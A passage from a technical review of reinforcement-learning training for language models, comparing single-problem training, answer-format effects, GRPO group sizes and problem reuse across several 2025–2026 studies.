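Wang and colleagues used many more verified answers than the one in the training set. To rank the 1,209 problems, they first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on all of them for 500 steps and measured how much each problem's success rate varied between epochs. This took another 512,000 checks, at 1,024 rollouts per step. The wind problem ranked first.

Wang and colleagues tried training on several high-ranked problems, one at a time, and the geometry problem, ranked 13th, stood out on the benchmarks. The headline score of 35.7 is therefore the best of several attempts.

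They also used the benchmarks to decide when to stop. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the six benchmarks. The benchmarks contain 1,547 questions, and the three smallest are run 8 times each, so scoring one checkpoint takes 2,247 checks. A run of 2,000 steps has 100 checkpoints, so scoring them all takes about 225,000 checks against answers outside the training set.

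The larger sets had the same treatment, so this doesn't obviously favor one problem over 1,209. But a developer who really had only one verified problem would not know which checkpoint to keep. That matters most for models whose scores rise and then fall, as the distilled model's did.

### Most solvable problems work

Even a low-ranked problem could produce a large gain. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of the list. Twelve of them raised its MATH500 score from 36.0 to between 64.0 and 74.4. Training on the problem ranked last of 1,209 brought the score to 72.2, close to the 74.0 from the wind problem.

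The result was similar for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on 16 randomly chosen problems raised its average by nearly 18 points, from 22.4 to 40.2. Training on the 16 top-ranked problems instead raised it to 42.5, about 2 points higher.

The training problem's subject didn't predict where the model would improve. The model scored 66.1 on the number theory part of MATH500 after training on one number theory problem, compared with 82.3 after training on one precalculus problem.

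The model almost never solved the two problems that helped least. The one with a wrong stored answer raised MATH500 to only 54.0, and the other, which was too hard, raised it to only 45.0. Nearly all their rollout groups would have provided no training signal.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports the same dependence in a small artificial setting, where the effect of training depended on the expected number of groups containing a success with the new behavior. When that number was near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck, so a single run could mislead in either direction. The one-problem results could be misleading for the same reason, since a score for one problem often comes from one run.

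Training on a single problem also seems to work better when the problem requires intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues reduced the wind problem to its last step, "calculate the cube root of 2,048", and trained on that alone. The average score reached only 30.0, compared with 35.0 for the complete problem, even though the cube root is the part the model finds hardest.

### Training without a correct answer

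Wang and colleagues tested how much a single stored answer contributes. They varied the terms of the training loss and the stored answer to the wind problem, then measured the best MATH500 score that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached. The policy loss is the term that contains the reward. The full loss adds the entropy loss and two terms that limit the model's weights and its drift from the starting point.

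| Loss | Stored answer | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 36.0 |
| Policy loss only | 12.8 | 71.8 |
| Full loss | 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Full loss | 12.7, the correct value | 73.4 |
| Full loss | 4, wrong but easy to guess | 57.0 |
| Full loss | A large wrong number the model never guesses | 64.4 |
| Entropy loss only | Not used | 63.4 |

The policy loss alone accounts for most of the improvement, and the two regularization terms make almost no difference. The small error in the stored answer does no visible harm.

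The score of 63.4 from entropy loss alone, reached after 20 steps without any reward, is harder to explain. Training with rewards on one of the 14 single problems also peaked at step 20, at 64.0, so the reward may have contributed almost nothing for that problem. Entropy loss can't replace the reward for long, because it soon makes the output random and the score falls to zero.

The results for the two wrong answers are consistent with this explanation. When the stored answer is one the model never gives, no rollout earns a reward, and the score is about the same as with entropy loss alone. When the stored answer is 4, the model learns to give that answer and scores lower than with no reward. Its best score is still 21 points above the untrained model's. Other researchers have since tested rewards assigned at random.

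Wang and colleagues also replaced some of the answers in the set of 1,209 problems with random wrong ones. With 60 percent of the answers wrong, the six-benchmark average fell only from 35.9 to 34.6. With 90 percent wrong, it fell to 31.2, even though about 120 problems still had correct answers. Training on the wind problem alone gave 35.0, so a large set with many wrong answers can be worse than one usable problem.

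*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports another experiment, which trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base without stored answers on six MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 800 rollouts for each. The reward depended on the model's own confidence, and the answers it favored were mostly wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. Two test problems show that this can happen, but they are too few to give a good estimate of how often it does.

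### How much of the gain is answer format?

The scoring program looks for the final answer in a box at the end of the response. Before training, only 60 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses on MATH500 contained a box. About 40 percent ended in repetition, which can prevent the model from reaching a final answer.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of fixing this by training the model with a reward for any answer the program could read, correct or not.

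| Training set | Reward for | MATH500 | Six-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind problem | Readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Wind problem | Correct answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems | Readable answer | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| 1,209 problems | Correct answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Rewarding answers only for being readable produces 67 percent of the average gain from training on one problem and 61 percent of the gain from training on 1,209. Most of the improvement with either set therefore requires no knowledge of the correct answer. Rewarding correctness as well adds 5.8 points with one problem and 7.2 with 1,209. This difference is small enough to be noise, but it suggests that the headline averages make the two sets look slightly more alike than they are.

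"Format" covers more than boxing a finished answer. Wang and colleagues had a larger language model search each full response for the correct answer, and by that measure the untrained model got 35.8 percent of MATH500 right. The standard scoring program gave 36.0 percent, so the untrained model was not solving problems and then failing to box the answers. Training made it reach correct answers more often, perhaps partly because it stopped repeating itself.

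Most of the gain came early. By step 60 of the run on the wind problem, 97 percent of responses had a boxed answer and the MATH500 score was 69.8. The best score, 74.0, came at step 1,860. The first 3 percent of the checks accounted for about 89 percent of the gain, and the remaining 1.8 million checks added roughly 4 points.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, much of the gain is available without training. When Wang and colleagues put the wind problem and a model-written solution into the prompt as an example, the model's average rose from 22.4 to 37.4. Training on the problem instead raised it to 40.2. The example helped the smaller model much less, giving an average of 25.5, compared with 35.0 after training.

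### A problem built to cover several subjects

Wang and colleagues trained and tested mostly on mathematics, but they also tested on two sets of school science questions. On the easier set, training on the geometry problem raised the score from 48.0 to 55.8, while training on the set of 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to find or build a single problem that would improve reasoning across many subjects.

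They first tried seven existing problems, one from each category of MATH. All seven scored about 0.6 on the *LIMR* measure, the lowest score that Li, Zou and Liu had accepted.

They then had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write about 500 problems that combine physics, chemistry and biology. They relied on these models to solve the problems correctly and supply the stored answers. Another language model listed the mathematical skills that each problem requires, and Li, Huang and colleagues chose the problem with the broadest range of skills.

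The chosen problem is to find how many photons of a certain wavelength it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The stored answer is 2, but it appears to be wrong. With the constants given, breaking the 30 bonds takes 9.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and two photons supply only 9.94 × 10⁻¹⁹. Every value in the problem is to be treated as exact, so the answer should be 3. As with the wind problem, a slight error in the stored answer didn't prevent a gain.

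Li, Huang and colleagues trained five models on this problem and on the roughly 8,000 problems of the MATH training set. Each cell below gives the MATH500 score and then the average over eight benchmarks, three of which are multiple-choice tests covering many subjects.

| Model | Untrained | About 8,000 MATH problems | DNA problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8 / 15.9 | 73.6 / 24.1 | 71.4 / 27.8 |
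| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 / 28.0 | 77.6 / 33.1 | 76.0 / 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.8 / 25.1 | 79.8 / 28.7 | 73.2 / 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.6 / 22.0 | 76.0 / 24.8 | 72.0 / 24.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 8.6 / 3.0 | 73.0 / 27.9 | 14.0 / 13.8 |

Every model scored higher on MATH500 when trained on the larger set. Training on the single problem gave a higher overall average for three of the five models, mainly because of the multiple-choice tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single problem's advantage persisted over three independent runs, with an average of 28.2 for the DNA problem and 24.6 for MATH.

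GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Qwen2.5-7B scored below that after training on either MATH (11.7 percent) or the DNA problem (21.3 percent). Many responses probably contained no option letter that the grading program could read. If so, part of the DNA problem's advantage over MATH again comes from answer format.

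The size of the advantage also depends on which test questions are used. On a sample of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.7 untrained, 22.5 after training on MATH and 38.4 after training on the DNA problem. On the full test, the scores were 30.3, 31.7 and 37.6. Training on the single problem still gives the highest score, but the gain over the untrained model is about 7 points instead of 34. Li, Huang and colleagues don't explain why the untrained model does so much better on the full test.

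### Was the comparison a fair one?

Li, Huang and colleagues trained for 140 steps, each using 128 copies of the problem with 16 rollouts per copy, for a total of about 287,000 checks. They don't give a separate number of steps for the larger sets. If it was also 140, the training runs used equal numbers of rollouts, and each MATH problem got about 36 over two visits, fewer than the 60 to 170 in most published recipes.

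Longer training would probably not have reversed the result. When Li, Huang and colleagues extended the runs, models trained on the larger sets kept improving on MATH500 but got worse on the multiple-choice tests. Models trained on a single problem were more stable on those tests.

The count of 287,000 leaves out the work of making the DNA problem, which included using some of the strongest models then available to write and solve about 500 candidate problems. It also leaves out the full training run needed for the *LIMR* scores of the seven existing problems.

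A larger difficulty is that the two training sets differ in content as well as size. The DNA problem combines several sciences, while the MATH set contains only mathematics, and many of the test questions are not about mathematics. A fairer test of set size would compare the DNA problem with a thousand problems of the same kind, but Li, Huang and colleagues didn't train on such a set.

The DNA problem's scientific setting can't explain most of its advantage over the MATH set. Rewriting the problem as pure mathematics lowered the model's average over eight subject areas only from 30.8 to 29.4, while training on the full MATH set gave 19.5. Training on a single MATH problem also gave a higher average over benchmarks than the full set for six of the seven problems. Training on thousands of mathematics problems may make the model worse at answering other kinds of question.

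Selecting problems differently also narrowed the gap. Training on the 1,389 problems from *LIMR* brought Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 26.2 over the eight benchmarks, compared with 24.1 for the full MATH set and 27.8 for the DNA problem, so the *LIMR* selection also worked on a second model.

Li, Huang and colleagues also tested the wind problem independently and again found transfer within mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-7B on it raised the score over all mathematics questions from 20.4 to 35.5, close to the 37.2 from training on the MATH set. On the full MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, the model trained on the wind problem scored 29.7, slightly below the untrained model.

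### Where one problem fails

Training on one problem failed most clearly with OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model that its developers had trained further on long-form reasoning before any reinforcement learning. One run of reinforcement learning on the MATH set raised its MATH500 score from 8.6 to 73.0, so the model could learn to solve most of those problems. Training on the DNA problem raised the score only to 14.0.

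The DNA run did raise OctoThinker's average on the multiple-choice tests from 0.2 to 26.2, slightly above the 25.2 from training on MATH. The model seems to have learned to answer in the expected form but not to solve the mathematics. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that success with so little data depends on the starting model's ability.

A poorly chosen problem can also harm a model that usually responds well. One of the seven MATH problems, about the area of a stripe painted around a silo, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 54.8 to 26.6. The other six raised it to about 70. All seven had nearly the same *LIMR* score, so that score did not distinguish the harmful problem from the others.

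There is also evidence that improvement on manageable problems doesn't carry over to the hardest ones. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compares the quality of a model's reasoning on problems it learns during training and problems it fails to learn. Quality improved substantially on the learnable problems but stayed low on many of the others. Training only on easy, learnable problems didn't improve reasoning on the unlearnable ones either. An average benchmark score can hide this because it can rise substantially from gains on problems that were already within the model's reach.

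## What do more attempts at the same problem add?

When a model makes more attempts at a problem in one visit, it is more likely to find a rare correct answer, and GRPO has more attempts to compare. But those extra rollouts could have gone to other problems or later visits. Experiments mostly find that the best group size, meaning the number of attempts per visit, grows with the total budget, and the widest of them finds that it then levels off. For one 7-billion-parameter model on fairly easy problems, it levels off at 512, well above the 8 to 64 used in the published GRPO recipes. Between 8 and 32, group size seems to matter little at a fixed number of rollouts per step.

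### How often a group gives a training signal

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt. Within one training step the weights don't change, so the *n* attempts in a group are independent. They all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In every other case the group gives a signal:

$$P(\text{signal}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The table below gives this probability for several success rates. The formula is symmetrical, so the probability is the same for a problem the model solves 99 percent of the time as for one it solves 1 percent of the time.

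| Success rate | *n* = 8 | *n* = 16 | *n* = 64 | *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40.1% |

Eight attempts are plenty for a problem that the model solves half the time. If the model solves a problem only 1 percent of the time, eight attempts usually all fail, and it takes hundreds to make at least one success nearly certain.

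A larger group is more likely to produce a signal on a hard problem, but it uses rollouts that could go to other problems. Suppose the training set contains many problems that the model solves 1 percent of the time, and the budget is 512 rollouts. The model can try 64 problems 8 times each, 8 problems 64 times each, or one problem 512 times. Each option yields about five successes on average. The expected number of groups with a signal is 4.9, 3.8 and 1.0, respectively, so small groups spread the successes over more problems.

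GRPO gives those successes different weights because it divides by the standard deviation. A lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65, while each of five successes in a group of 512 has about +10. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.88 and +0.99.

### Dividing a fixed batch between problems and attempts

A simple model of noise, not taken from any of the papers, illustrates what the best group size might depend on. Suppose each step uses *B* rollouts, divided into *B_p* problems with *n* attempts each. The update is an average over the batch. Its direction is partly random because different problems push the weights in different directions, with variance *V*_between, and so do different attempts at the same problem, with variance *V*_within.

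The variance of the whole update is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{B_p}\left[V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n-1}\right]$$

The divisor is *n* − 1 because GRPO compares each attempt with an average taken from the same group, and a group of one has nothing to compare. Since *B_p* equals *B* / *n*, this becomes

$$\frac{1}{B}\left[n\,V_{\text{between}} + \frac{n}{n-1}\,V_{\text{within}}\right]$$

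Larger groups increase the first term, because the batch covers fewer problems, and reduce the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the group size with the least noise:

$$n^* = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

If attempts at one problem vary 225 times as much as problems do, the best group size is 16, but a group size of 8 or 32 raises the variance by less than 4 percent. The ratio would have to be about 261,000 for the best group size to be 512.

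*B* doesn't appear in the formula for *n*\*, so according to this model, a developer with twice the budget should train on twice as many problems, or for twice as many steps, and keep the group size the same.

The model assumes that fresh problems are always available and that learning one problem doesn't undo progress on another. It also treats the ratio of the two variances as constant, although success rates change during training. All three assumptions can fail in actual training runs.

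### The best group size grows with the budget

Cheng and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with three base models and about 120,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either about 6,000 easy mathematics problems, which the model initially solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, or 5,000 hard ones, which it initially solved at most once in 16 attempts.

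The experiments used group sizes (rollouts per problem) from 8 to 2,048 and batches of 32 to 1,024 problems. A curve for each group size plotted the score on 300 held-out problems against the total number of rollouts. Comparing the curves showed which group size gave the best score at each total.

At a given budget, group size affects only how each problem's attempts are divided between visits. Ten million rollouts on 6,000 problems, for example, come to about 1,670 attempts per problem. At 32 problems per step:

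- with groups of 8, the run has about 39,000 steps and visits each problem about 208 times;
- with groups of 512, it has about 610 steps and visits each problem about 3 times.

Small groups did best at low budgets because they allowed many early updates, but their scores leveled off sooner. The best group size rose steadily with the budget, up to a limit. On the easy set the limit was 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On the hard set the limit was smaller, and groups of 512 finished with lower scores.

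This contradicts the noise model, in which the optimum is the same at every budget. Part of the explanation may be that Cheng and colleagues kept the number of problems per step at 32 in this comparison, so a run with groups of 512 had 64 times as many rollouts per step as a run with groups of 8. Perhaps long runs benefit from larger batches, whether those contain more problems or more attempts at each problem.

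Batch size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, at least on easy problems. When Cheng and colleagues varied the group size and the number of problems per batch separately, the score on the easy set varied by 9.2 percent with group size and 1.9 percent with the number of problems. Their full sweep covered a wider range of group sizes (a factor of 256) than of problems per batch (a factor of 32), which may account for some of the difference.

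They also compared runs with the same total batch size. Short runs did better when the batch held many problems, while long runs did better with fewer problems and more attempts at each.

The results on the hard set were less clear. Varying the group size changed the score by 3.1 percent, and varying the number of problems changed it by 2.2 percent. These effects are too close to rank, because the main evaluation uses four attempts per held-out problem, or 1,200 in total, which leaves sampling noise of around one percentage point in the score. With the total batch fixed, the best group size rose and fell as the number of steps increased.

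Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems has stages. At first, small groups of rollouts contain almost no successes, so larger groups help. Once the model can solve a few problems, more problems per batch keep it from overfitting to those few. Later, larger groups help again. These stages would explain the irregular results, but the team didn't test this interpretation separately.

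### Why a better average isn't the reason

Larger groups could help simply by giving GRPO a more accurate group average. Cheng and colleagues tested this with three runs of 128 problems per step. The first used 256 attempts per problem and the second used 64. The third generated 256 attempts to calculate the average but trained on a random 64 of them.

The third run did about as well as the run with groups of 64, so a more precise average added almost nothing. This fits the noise model, in which the error in a group's average is already a small part of the total noise at 64 attempts. The run that trained on all 256 attempts did better than both of these runs.

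Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger groups help mainly by broadening exploration. The experiment rules out a more accurate average as the main cause, but it doesn't fully establish that exploration is, because training on four times as many attempts also averages out more of the noise in each update.

### Progress on one problem can undo progress on another

Cheng and colleagues prefer interference as the explanation. All problems share the same weights, so an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another.

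With only one training problem, interference can't occur. Cheng and colleagues analyze this case by treating each possible response as a separate option with its own probability. After *t* updates with *n* attempts each, the remaining error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{a}{n\,t} + \frac{b}{t}$$

where *a* depends on the noise in the updates and *b* doesn't. At a fixed total of *n* × *t* attempts, the first term is constant and the second shrinks as the number of updates grows. Frequent small updates are therefore best for a single problem. Since the experiments with thousands of problems show the opposite at high budgets, something about training on many problems together must favor larger groups.

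Cheng and colleagues looked for interference by comparing success rates across the training problems after runs with groups of 8 and 128 that used the same total number of rollouts. On the easy set, groups of 8 left the model almost always solving some problems and almost never solving others, though it had initially solved every problem at least 30 percent of the time. With groups of 128, success rates were more even. On the hard set, groups of 128 left fewer problems completely unsolved.

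The uneven results after training with groups of 8 are good evidence that interference occurs, but weaker evidence that larger groups themselves reduce it. The small-group run may have lost some problems because it moved further from its starting point. With equal rollouts, it makes 16 times as many updates. Cheng and colleagues scale the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, with the square root of the batch size, so each update is a quarter as large. Together, the updates would still move the model four times as far if they all pointed the same way.

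Interference also depends on which problems are in the set. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained only on problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, and the model became much worse at easier problems. Replacing half the set with easier problems largely prevented this, though the model did slightly worse on the hard ones. Groups of 64 again did better than groups of 8 at high budgets, except on a test set so easy that extra training hardly mattered.

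### More reliable answers or more problems solved

A model's average score can rise because it becomes more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes, which Cheng and colleagues call sharpening, or because it starts solving new ones, which they call coverage. They measure sharpening with worst@4, the share of problems for which all four attempts succeed, and coverage with best@4, another name for pass@4.

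If a problem's success rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, its chance of passing the worst@4 test rises from 6 to 66 percent. Its chance of passing best@4 was already 94 percent. If another problem's success rate rises from 0 to 10 percent, best@4 rises from 0 to 34 percent and worst@4 stays near zero.

On the easy set, worst@4 peaked at a larger group size than best@4. The model already found correct answers to these problems, so large groups helped it find them consistently. On the hard set, best@4 peaked at the larger group size. Large groups mainly increased the number of problems solved at least once, while smaller groups were better for reliability.

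The conflict was strongest on problems that the base model had failed 128 times. Best@4 kept improving as groups grew, but worst@4 peaked with groups of 64 and could fall with groups of 256. A developer who plans to sample several answers to each question and check them may therefore want larger groups than one who needs a single reliable answer.

This also helps explain why smaller groups give a better average score on the hard set, even though successes there are rare. Large groups use many attempts on problems that the model still can't solve, while small groups allow more updates on the problems it has begun to solve. On their project's web page, Cheng and colleagues add that the model needs a minimum number of successive updates before it makes progress on hard problems, which leaves less of the budget for large groups.

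### A smaller problem set supports smaller groups

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the best group size depends on the number of distinct problems. With 6,000 problems, scores on held-out problems kept improving up to groups of 512. With 500 problems, the best group size was 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting, with held-out scores falling as training continued.

At any budget, the smaller set of 500 problems allows 12 times as many attempts per problem. Large groups of attempts do best only at high budgets, and the model trained on 500 problems began to overfit before larger groups could outperform smaller ones. The additional attempts therefore didn't make up for having fewer problems.

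The comparison covers only two set sizes, so it doesn't show how the best group size changes between them. Small sets also don't all start to overfit at the same point. In the one-problem runs by Wang and colleagues, scores kept rising for well over a thousand steps.

The best group size varied with the base model too. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, larger groups did better than groups of 8 at high budgets. On easy problems, however, held-out scores leveled off or fell once groups reached 128. The limit of 512 was found for one model and one set, so a developer with a different model would have to find the limit again.

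The general trend was more robust. Cheng and colleagues also saw it with two other training algorithms, including PPO, and when they measured budgets in generated tokens instead of rollouts. Larger groups also gave higher scores on AIME 2024, which was not in the training data.

### Between 8 and 32 attempts, little changes

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered when the total number of rollouts per step stayed the same. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, using groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per problem. At their usual batch of 768 rollouts, going from groups of 8 to groups of 32 reduces the number of problems per step from 96 to 24.

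One study compared runs by fitting a curve to the score on 1,000 held-out problems as computing time increased. The curve has a ceiling, which the score approaches after very long training, and a steepness, which describes how efficiently it gets there. Changing the group size, which is the number of attempts per problem, left the curves essentially unchanged.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who tested a much wider range of group sizes. The noise model predicts only small differences between group sizes of 8 and 32 if the optimum lies in that range. Khatri and colleagues also estimate an error of about 0.02 in the fitted ceiling, based on three repeated runs, so they could have missed a difference of a point or two. They think clearer differences may appear with batches larger than about 2,000.

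Total batch size did matter in their experiments. With larger batches, models improved more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving even while the held-out score rose. But Cheng and colleagues found that varying the number of problems per batch within a moderate range had only small effects. The two groups used different models, problem sets and algorithms, and neither experiment shows why their results differ.

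### Hundreds of attempts for a model that has stopped improving

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tested a much larger change. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and had stopped improving, and continued training it with groups of either 16 or 512 rollouts per problem. The table shows the scores after similar total numbers of rollouts, and after further training with the larger groups.

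| Group size | Problems per step | Extra steps | Rollouts generated | Hours | Math | Code | Logic and other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0 | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 512 | 535 | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 128 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 128 | 191 | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

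After 10 to 11 million rollouts, groups of 512 were ahead by 0.6 points in mathematics, 0.6 in code and 1.3 on the puzzles. In a separate comparison after about 140 hours, covering more than 10,000 test results, their average advantage was 0.33 percentage points. Liu and colleagues show that this advantage is statistically significant, but it is small for more than ten million attempts.

With the larger groups, each step also trained on 65,536 rollouts instead of 8,192, and Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate to suit the larger batch. Without a run that had the same batch size but used groups of 16 and 4,096 problems per step, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from more attempts at each problem and how much from the larger batch.

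Some of the time saved comes from using the hardware more efficiently. With groups of 512, the chips could generate many responses to the same prompt together, and generation ran at 72.4 rollouts per second instead of 36.5. Large groups therefore take fewer hours even when they need no fewer rollouts or outcome checks.

Larger groups also lacked a signal less often. Like *DAPO*, the training program discards groups without a signal and samples replacements. It kept 41 percent of the rollouts it generated with groups of 16 and 62 percent with groups of 512.

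A problem with a success rate between 1 and 99 percent almost always gives a signal in 512 attempts. The run with 512 attempts per problem still discarded 38 percent of the problems drawn, so more than a third must have been outside that range, solved either almost always or almost never. On some benchmarks neither group size produced consistent gains, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for the hardest problems.

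They also give a theoretical argument for large groups. An update makes the correct tokens in the sample more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Since probabilities must add up to 1, this also changes the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't sample, and it can make correct ones among them less likely. With *N* attempts, the expected size of this side effect for a token with probability *p* is proportional to

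$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

For a token with a probability of 1 percent, going from 16 to 512 attempts makes this term about 146 times smaller. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, large groups eliminated the harmful drops.

However, the simulation used 1,000 steps for every group size, so groups of 512 had 32 times as many attempts in total as groups of 16, and the largest groups, of 51,200, had 3,200 times as many. The simulation shows that larger groups make each update safer, but not that they are the best use of a fixed number of attempts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any group size between 16 and 512 on a real model, so the best value could lie anywhere in that range or above it.

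### The answer depends on what stays fixed

Tan and colleagues show that the apparent benefit of more attempts can depend on how results are compared, even within one experiment. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts per problem and plotted the results in two ways.

After the same number of distinct problems, runs with groups of 32 attempts per problem always had the lowest error. But by then they had made eight times as many attempts as runs with groups of 4, and this comparison ignores the extra computation. When runs used equal computation, small groups did better if the total was low, and large groups did better if it was high.

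The second result agrees with the trend Cheng and colleagues found, and it appears even with groups no larger than 32. The training data contained more than 50,000 problems, so overfitting to a small set is unlikely to be the only cause.

The table below puts the comparisons together.

| Experiment | Group sizes | What stays the same | What else changes as groups grow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
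| Cheng and colleagues, 32 problems per step | 8 to 2,048 | Problems per step, total rollouts | Fewer steps, larger batches | Best size rises with budget, up to 512 on easy problems |
| Cheng and colleagues, fixed batch | Varied with problems per step | Rollouts per step, number of steps | Fewer problems per step | Best size rises with steps on easy problems, irregular on hard ones |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 to 32 | Rollouts per step | Fewer problems per step | Almost no difference |
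| Liu and colleagues | 16 and 512 | Total rollouts, approximately | Fewer steps, larger batches, fewer problems per step, higher learning rate | 512 better by 0.6 to 1.3 points |
| Tan and colleagues, by problems | 4 to 32 | Distinct problems seen | More rollouts | 32 always best |
| Tan and colleagues, by computation | 4 to 32 | Total computation | Fewer problems seen | Best size rises with budget |

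For a developer with few trusted answers and plenty of computing power, the comparison by distinct problems is the relevant one, and more attempts per problem clearly help until the model overfits. If problems are plentiful but computing power is limited, the evidence supports using few attempts per problem in short runs and more in long runs. The gain from going beyond 32 attempts per problem is well supported only for long runs, and its size depends on the model and the problems.

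### Giving different problems different numbers of attempts

All these experiments give every problem in a run the same number of attempts. This appears wasteful. In the first table in this section, eight attempts are enough for a problem the model solves 50 percent of the time but far too few for one it solves 1 percent of the time. Adaptive allocation varies the number of attempts by problem. Cheng and colleagues mention one such method, Knapsack RL, which divides a budget of attempts among the problems instead of giving each the same number.

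Even a simple adaptive method could save many rollouts. Suppose a batch contains 50 problems that the model solves on 50 percent of attempts and 50 that it solves on 1 percent. Giving each problem 64 attempts takes 6,400 rollouts and produces a signal for about 74 problems. Alternatively, the model could attempt every problem 8 times and make 56 more attempts only at the problems where all 8 failed. That would take about 3,400 rollouts and produce a signal for almost the same number of problems.

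This calculation counts groups with a signal, so a 47 percent saving doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for 47 percent less work. The rule also distorts the group averages. If a problem with a 1 percent success rate is solved once in its first 8 attempts, it gets no more attempts, and its success rate appears to be 12.5 percent. GRPO would then give that success an advantage of +2.65, compared with +7.9 if the problem had one success in 64 attempts.

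A cruder form of adaptation is to stop attempting problems that have become easy. Khatri and colleagues track each problem's success rate and permanently remove the problem once the rate reaches 90 percent. In their tests, this raised the ceiling that the model's score approached. By the formula, a problem with a 90 percent success rate would still produce a signal in 81.5 percent of groups of 16, so the rule discards some usable groups to make room for harder problems.

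Khatri and colleagues also tested leaving groups without a signal out of the batch average. Unlike *DAPO*, this method doesn't sample replacements, so it needs no extra rollouts, and it also raised the ceiling. The effects may be smaller in a well-tuned recipe. When they combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how efficiently they reached it.

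Replacing discarded groups can require many extra rollouts. In Liu and colleagues' run with groups of 16, the model generated 10.4 million rollouts, but only about 4.3 million (41 percent) were used for training. The program had to check all of them to decide which to keep.

Adaptive rules also need an upper limit on attempts. A problem that the model solves 0.1 percent of the time needs 1,000 attempts on average for one success, and a problem that it can't solve would use up any budget. The hard-set results suggest setting the limit well below the point where every problem yields a success, at least when the aim is a high average score.

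## How long can the same problems be reused before new ones are needed?

In the most direct test so far, training on each mathematics problem 25 times worked about as well as training on new problems, while training on each 100 times led to overfitting. Neither number is a general limit. A set also stops being useful when the model solves nearly every problem in it, because GRPO learns from differences between results on the same problem. Programs can generate unlimited new problems, but new kinds of problem seem to help more than new examples of one kind.

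### Fewer problems, more visits

Tan and colleagues held the total number of draws constant and varied the number of distinct problems, so a smaller set meant a higher reuse factor. For each run, they took a random subset of a pool of more than 50,000 mathematics problems, kept the pool's mix of difficulties, and cycled through the subset until they reached the total. For instance, a run of 50,000 draws could use 50,000 problems once each, 2,000 problems 25 times each, or 500 problems 100 times each.

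Tan and colleagues define test loss as the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. It barely changed for reuse factors up to 25, but a factor of 100 caused clear overfitting. They conclude that the total amount of training matters more than the number of distinct problems.

That conclusion holds at a fixed total. 25 passes over 50,000 problems may not be as good as one pass over 1.25 million, since a longer run may exhaust problems that a shorter one doesn't. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more visits per problem from the effect of a smaller set, because the run with the most visits always has the fewest problems. Cheng and colleagues also saw overfitting with a set of 500 problems.

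Reuse also changes the order in which the model sees problems. Tan and colleagues sort each subset from easy to hard and repeat that order on every pass, so a model trained for one pass sees easy problems only at the start, while a model trained for 25 passes returns to them 24 times. If the order affects learning, the measured effect of reuse includes that effect too.

### Larger models get more from each new problem

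Tan and colleagues also fitted a formula to the test loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters after training on *D* distinct problems:

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

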